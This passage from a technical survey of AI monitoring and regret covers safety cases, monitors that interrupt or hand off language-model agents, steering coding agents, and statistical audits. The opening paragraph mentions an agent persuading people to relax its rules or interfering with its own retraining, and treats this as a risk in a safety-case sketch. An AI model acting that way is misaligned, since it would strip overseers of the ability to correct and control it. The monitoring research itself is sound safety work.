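When another commenter on the UK AISI post doubted that the set-up would hold, the team agreed the fourth claim was the weakest part of the sketch. It said the sketch should have put more emphasis on the chance that the agent persuades people to relax the rules or interferes with its own retraining. The team had spent less time on this claim because it hoped to extend the work to high-stakes settings, which would need a different argument.

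In a high-stakes setting, Z may be 1. An agent that errs independently on 0.1% of its actions is then almost certain to cause serious harm within 10,000 actions. Retraining comes too late to help, so developers would have to know in advance that the model will behave well in unfamiliar situations. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating many candidate actions and applying something like online training to them before the agent takes one. They say this would reduce regret but not completely solve the problem.

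### The view from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, criticise alignment safety cases in general. They argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following much of the established method. In established industries, work on a safety case begins when a system is designed and continues until it is retired. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Alignment safety cases, by contrast, tend to focus on whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent, since some papers consider only catastrophes.

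The critics list the debate sketch among the works they discuss but don't examine its argument in detail. Their criticism about timing applies to it less than to most, because the sketch is largely about how to train the model and keep training it after release. Their criticism about hazards applies more. Safety engineers identify hazards first and derive the requirements from them. For the research agent, they would first list the ways it could sabotage a paper, estimate Z, and decide what risk is tolerable, then set the error rate and the retraining schedule. With Z = 30 and a tolerable risk of 1 in 1,000 runs, they would know before training began that an average error rate of 0.1% was about 300 times too high.

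## Language-model agents with a monitor that can interrupt

A safety case sets a tolerable error rate before an agent starts work. Once the agent is working, a person or program must also decide when to stop it. Often this is a monitor, a program that reads the record of the task so far and then lets the agent continue, ends the attempt, or hands the task to a person or a stronger model. A rule for making these choices is a policy, and one can measure its regret against the best choice in each case.

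### Two tasks with the same risk

Monitors usually intervene when the estimated probability of failure crosses a threshold. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule can do badly even when the estimate is exactly right.

Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handoff to a stronger model subtracts 0.05. In each of two tasks, the agent has an 82% chance of failing if it continues, so continuing is worth −0.64 on average. In the first task, the stronger model would succeed 90% of the time, so a handoff is worth 0.75 on average and the monitor should choose it. In the second, the agent has already done something irreversible that makes success impossible. A handoff is then worth −1.05, so the monitor should quit, although it receives the same 82% failure probability as in the first task.

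Better calibration doesn't help. The scores may already be calibrated, meaning that 82% of the tasks with a score of 82% do fail. Recalibration typically preserves the order of the scores, so any threshold on the new scores picks out the same tasks as some threshold on the old ones.

Write h for the record of the task so far, Q_a(h) for the expected utility of choosing action a at that point, and g(h) for the score. The loss from seeing only the score is

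$$\text{Gap}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q_a(h)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[Q_a(h) \mid g(h)\right]\right].$$

The first term is the average utility when the monitor makes the best use of the whole record, and the second is the average utility when it makes the best use of the score alone. More data can't close the gap between them, because both terms already assume the monitor has the exact expected values it needs.

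Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose action a beats every alternative by at least γ in one group of states, and action b does so in another. Let q_a and q_b be the shares of these groups among the states with a given score. Any rule that sees only the score then has an average regret of at least

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\min(q_a, q_b)\right].$$

For example, suppose half the states with a given score need interruption, the other half need continuation, and each wrong choice adds at least 0.4 to regret. Always interrupting, always continuing and tossing a coin are each wrong half the time on average. Average regret at that score is therefore at least 0.2 per decision, or a total of 2,000 over 10,000 decisions. If 90% of the states needed interruption, the minimum average would fall to 0.04.

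A monitor that learns its threshold from experience can have zero regret against the best threshold and still lose 0.2 per decision against a rule that uses the record. Any regret figure for a monitor should therefore state what information its comparators can use.

### Running every alternative from the same point

To measure this loss, Zhang and colleagues used replayable simulations. They returned an agent to a chosen point in a task, ran each available action from there and recorded the results, which gives the monitor's designer full feedback. Their main tests used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with two small language models as agents. The monitor could let the agent continue, hand over to an expert planning program or quit.

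A threshold on the risk score had an average regret of 0.506 per decision over 26 repetitions, although the score's calibration error was only 0.06. Even thresholds that the researchers chose after seeing the test results had a regret of 0.275. A controller that used 26 features of the record had a regret of 0.110.

These monitors differed in several ways, so Zhang and colleagues ran a second comparison in which only the training labels changed.

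| What the monitor learned to predict | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Utility of a handoff minus utility of continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether a handoff succeeds | 0.124 |
| Utility of a handoff | 0.094 |
| Both utilities, predicted separately | 0.069 |

Labels that included the result of the handoff removed most of the regret. Using the difference between the two utilities worked less well than using the handoff's utility alone, probably because the difference can be near zero both when the two options would succeed and when they would fail. The monitor should quit only if both would fail. The moderation algorithm BACID likewise ranks posts by how much a review would save rather than by how likely they are to be harmful.

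When the risk score was above 0.7, the best action was a handoff in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. A successful handoff was worth at least 0.75 after costs, and a failed handoff was worth at least 1 less than quitting. A monitor that responded the same way to every score above 0.7 would therefore lose at least 0.34 per decision. In a related test, recalibrating the agents' self-reported confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged at 0.318.

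Zhang and colleagues then tried a more realistic handoff, to GPT-5.4, on 300 new tasks. The controller handed over 35% of the tasks and 45% ended in success. The threshold rule handed over 48%, and only 37% succeeded. With failures penalized as much as successes were rewarded, the threshold rule's average utility was −0.146, worse than the −0.010 for quitting every task at the first decision. The controller scored 0.020, only 0.030 better than quitting, and Zhang and colleagues give no interval for this difference.

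A monitor's interruptions are also useful only if the intervention that follows helps. On questions from HotpotQA, where the intervention was to have the same model check its own answer, the controller reduced regret by only 0.019, and the 95% interval included zero. No test used a human as the fallback. The value of a handoff to a person would also depend on the monitor's earlier decisions, because those can affect the person's queue and attention.

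### When the monitor sees only what it chose

A monitor that learns while deployed usually can't replay anything, and sees only the outcome of the action it chose. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing What Policies Learn From*, give a regret bound for a controller in this position. Their controller works during training, where it chooses how to generate extra attempts from promising points in a task. With T decisions and a set 𝓑 of possible interventions, its regret is at most of order

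$$\sqrt{T\,|\mathcal{B}|} + D_T + A_T,$$

up to logarithmic factors. D_T measures how much the value of the interventions drifts as the agent changes, and A_T measures how badly the controller's model fits those values. With 10,000 decisions and eight interventions, the first term is about 283. If the controller's model is off by 0.05 per decision, A_T is 500, and it keeps growing in proportion to T.

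Coding agents often provide even less feedback. An agent may take 200 turns to fix a bug, and the only score is whether the final program passes its tests. If a monitor intervenes on 30 of those turns, the score doesn't show which interventions helped. Luan, Qiu and colleagues study this problem in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026). Their interventions are steering policies, which adjust the model's internal activations to discourage habits such as endless investigation. The comparator is the best of K steering policies, used on every turn.

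The learner also gets hints, which are predictions of each policy's reward on the coming turn. In the experiments, the hints came from how close each policy would keep the model's activations to a normal range. The algorithm works as follows:

1. On each turn, add the hints for the current task to the estimated rewards from earlier tasks, and give policies with higher totals a higher probability.
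2. Choose a policy using random numbers drawn once per task, so that there is a good chance of using one policy throughout.
3. When the task ends, check whether a single policy controlled every turn. If so, subtract the sum of its hints from the task's score. What remains is the total error in that policy's hints.
4. Divide this error by the probability that the policy would control the whole task, and use the result to correct its estimated reward.

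Exp4 divides by a probability for the same reason. Here, the algorithm estimates only the errors in the hints, so its estimates are less noisy when the hints are good.

Let L be the greatest number of turns in a task. V adds up the squared errors of the hints, taking the worst error on each turn and multiplying it by the number of turns in the task. Luan and colleagues prove that regret over T turns is at most of order

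$$\sqrt{KV} + KL\,\log\left(1 + \frac{T}{KL}\right),$$

and that no algorithm can improve on √(KV) by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In a task of 256 turns, hints that are always off by 0.1 add about 655 to V.

The proof gives explicit constants, so we can calculate the bound for one of the experiments, which has eight policies and 500 tasks of up to 256 turns. If every task runs to full length, the largest possible regret is 128,000. The bound is about 84,000 with perfect hints and 107,000 with hints that are off by 0.1. Even with perfect hints, the bound takes about 5,500 tasks to fall to 10% of the largest possible regret. These figures are for a version of the algorithm that is given V in advance. The version in the coding experiments isn't given V, and its bound is looser.

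The theorem also assumes that a task's score is the sum of the rewards for its turns, and that those rewards don't depend on what the learner did earlier. Neither assumption fits coding well. When a program passes its tests, there is no obvious reward to assign to a single turn, and steering the agent on turn 5 changes the problem it faces on turn 6. The bound is on external regret, so it doesn't account for how steering affects later turns.

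The method still did well on benchmarks. Using it with one type of steering, an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B solved 65% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62% for a fixed steering policy and 55% without steering. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the respective figures were 34.8%, 32.6% and 28.1%. An algorithm that learned only from task scores did no better than fixed steering of this type on either benchmark.

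Luan and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these results. The gap between 34.8% and 32.6% is two tasks. The three-point gap on SWE-bench Verified has a margin of error of about six points, assuming the two results are independent. The results also don't measure regret, which would require running all eight candidate policies on every task.

### Escalation to a clinician

*Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) describes a system that screens messages for signs of self-harm. Three copies of a language model, with prompts for frontline screening, clinical review and legal compliance, examine a message in turn. Each can label it safe or unsafe, which settles the case, or pass it on. If all three pass it on, a clinician decides.

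At each stage, the system repeatedly queries the model for a label until one label is clearly the most frequent. If it reaches the call limit first, it passes the message to the clinician. Every message went to the clinician when the limit was 50 calls per stage, but about 4% did on the main dataset when the limit was 100.

Karnam and Joshi measure the system's regret against a policy that always gives the label the model would give most often. If the model labels a suicidal message safe nine times in ten, this policy labels it safe too, and the system incurs no regret for missing it. Their claim that regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of cases therefore doesn't support their conclusion that a hospital won't see errors accumulate in proportion to its volume.

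The proof also assumes that the model's answers are independent and that one label is more frequent than the others by a minimum margin. It treats the calls needed to settle one message as if they were whole cases, after which the system has finished learning, but settling one message reveals little about which label the model would favour for the next. Karnam and Joshi also say that doubling the number of patients adds only about 0.69 to total mistakes, but they leave out the bound's multiplier. With three labels, three stages and a margin of 0.4, doubling adds about 117 mistakes, even if the remaining constants are 1.

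The measured errors fit this reading. On 161 labelled examples, the system missed 28.3% of the unsafe ones, the same share as a single call to the model. At that rate, misses grow in proportion to the number of unsafe messages. Karnam and Joshi attribute many of the misses to mistakes in the dataset's labels. The system wrongly flagged 9.5% of safe examples (4 of 42), compared with 15.9% (7 of 44) for the single call, but these counts are small and the system made 80 to 90 times as many calls.

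*Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (Oliver, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It claims regret of order √T for a system that delegates each task to one of several agents. The comparator picks the best agent for each task, but the rule in the theorem keeps a single weight per agent and ignores the task. If there are two agents, each able to do only one of two kinds of task, and the kinds alternate, the rule fails on about half the tasks and the comparator on none. The √T rate can therefore hold in general only against the best single agent. The rule also updates every agent's weight after every task, which requires knowing how the agents that weren't chosen would have done.

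### Measured regret in language models

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the regret of GPT-4 and other language models on standard online learning problems. They showed each model the past losses of two actions and asked for the probability of choosing each action in the next round. In most cases, regret appeared to grow sublinearly, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard algorithms. The models tended to compare total or average past losses and add some randomness, much as those algorithms do.

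A finite experiment can show only a trend in regret. Over 500 rounds of random losses, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as T^0.85, compared with T^0.6 for a standard algorithm. At these rates, each doubling of the number of rounds cuts average regret by only about 10% for GPT-4o, compared with about 24% for the standard algorithm.

Park and colleagues also found simple failures. In one test, whichever action the model favoured received a loss of 10 and the other received 0. On average, a model that gives its favourite a probability of 90% loses 9 per round, while the better fixed action loses at most 5. For GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the data were compatible with regret growing in proportion to T. Small networks trained directly to minimise regret avoided the failure. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends this training to swap regret, which compares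 an agent with versions of itself that replace every use of one action with another.

Later studies used bandit feedback. *TextBandit* (2025) tested four small models on problems described only in words. Regret fell quickly for Qwen3-4B but stayed high for the larger Qwen3-8B, so size alone didn't predict performance.

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) used a clothing recommendation task and changed only the names of its three actions, which had average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The names were either random strings or "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", in the right order or with the top and bottom names swapped. In the table, 0 means that the model always chose the best action and 1 that it always chose the worst.

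| | Random strings | Accurate names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With swapped names, OLMo chose the worst action every time. Gemini did much better with swapped names, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the names misleadingly described the clothes themselves. Each language model's figure averages only ten trials, and none of the three models was among the strongest of 2026. But the effect is large enough that regret measured with one description of a task can't be assumed to hold for another, so an operator who wants to know a particular agent's regret has to measure it on that agent's own work.

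### What a random audit can establish

Suppose an operator draws 2,000 decisions at random from an agent's records. For each decision, an auditor marks as right or wrong what the agent did and what each of 50 comparators would have done. The comparators might be monitors with different thresholds. On each decision, the agent's loss minus a comparator's loss lies between −1 and 1, and the average of these differences is the estimated gap for that comparator.

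Hoeffding's inequality needs no other information about the losses, as long as the sampled decisions are independent. With n decisions, M comparators and confidence 1 − δ, it limits the error in all the estimated gaps at once to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2M/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For 2,000 decisions, 50 comparators and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.087, or about 9 percentage points either way. With a single comparator it would be about 6 points. The extra 3 points are needed because the operator may pick the best comparator after seeing the results.

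This margin is wide because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the possibility that every difference is −1 or 1. In practice, most differences are zero, since the agent and the comparator are usually both right or both wrong. Suppose both are wrong in 6% of cases, the agent alone in 4% and the comparator alone in 2%. The estimated gap is 2 points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.24. A normal approximation, with the same allowance for 50 comparators, gives a margin of 1.8 points, which is just small enough to distinguish the gap from zero. Getting the same margin from Hoeffding's inequality would take about 47,000 audited decisions.

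Part of this improvement comes from scoring the agent and the comparator on the same cases, called pairing. If the auditor used a separate sample of 2,000 cases for each, their shared mistakes wouldn't cancel, and the margin would be about 3 points.

The normal approximation can be too optimistic when errors are rare. An operator who wants a guarantee can use the empirical Bernstein bound, which also takes account of the measured variance v:

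$$\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(4M/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{14\ln(4M/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

In this example it gives 4.2 points, less than half of Hoeffding's margin but too wide to rule out a gap of zero.

All these margins assume independent decisions. If the 2,000 decisions come from 40 tasks of 50 decisions each, and differences within a task have a correlation of 0.1, the sample gives only as much information as about 340 independent decisions, and the margin of 1.8 points grows to 4.4. The household experiments have the same problem, and Zhang and colleagues calculate most of their intervals from whole repetitions instead of single decisions.

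The auditor must also score actions that nobody took. Suppose a comparator would have interrupted the agent in 300 of the 2,000 cases where the deployed monitor let it continue. The records show only what happened when it continued. If nobody can tell what an interruption would have led to, the comparator's loss could be 0 or 1 in each of these 300 cases, so the gap could lie in a range 15 points wide, before any sampling error. As with the bail records, more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range.

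Replaying the task supplies the missing outcomes, but it can overstate regret. If two actions each succeed half the time, independently, at least one succeeds in 75% of replays. Even a perfect monitor would succeed in only 50%, because it cannot predict which action will succeed. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, its measured regret would be 0.25. Zhang and colleagues point out in *Calibration Is Not Control* that this excess cancels when two monitors are compared on the same recorded outcomes, so the difference between their regrets is more reliable than either figure alone.

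When an agent sends emails or changes a live database, its operator may be unable to replay the task to see what would have happened under a different decision about interrupting. In a small share of cases where either interrupting or letting the agent continue is acceptable, the operator could choose between them at random and weight the results as in the bail example. Otherwise, an expert has to judge what would have happened, and any bias in those judgments carries over into the estimated regret.
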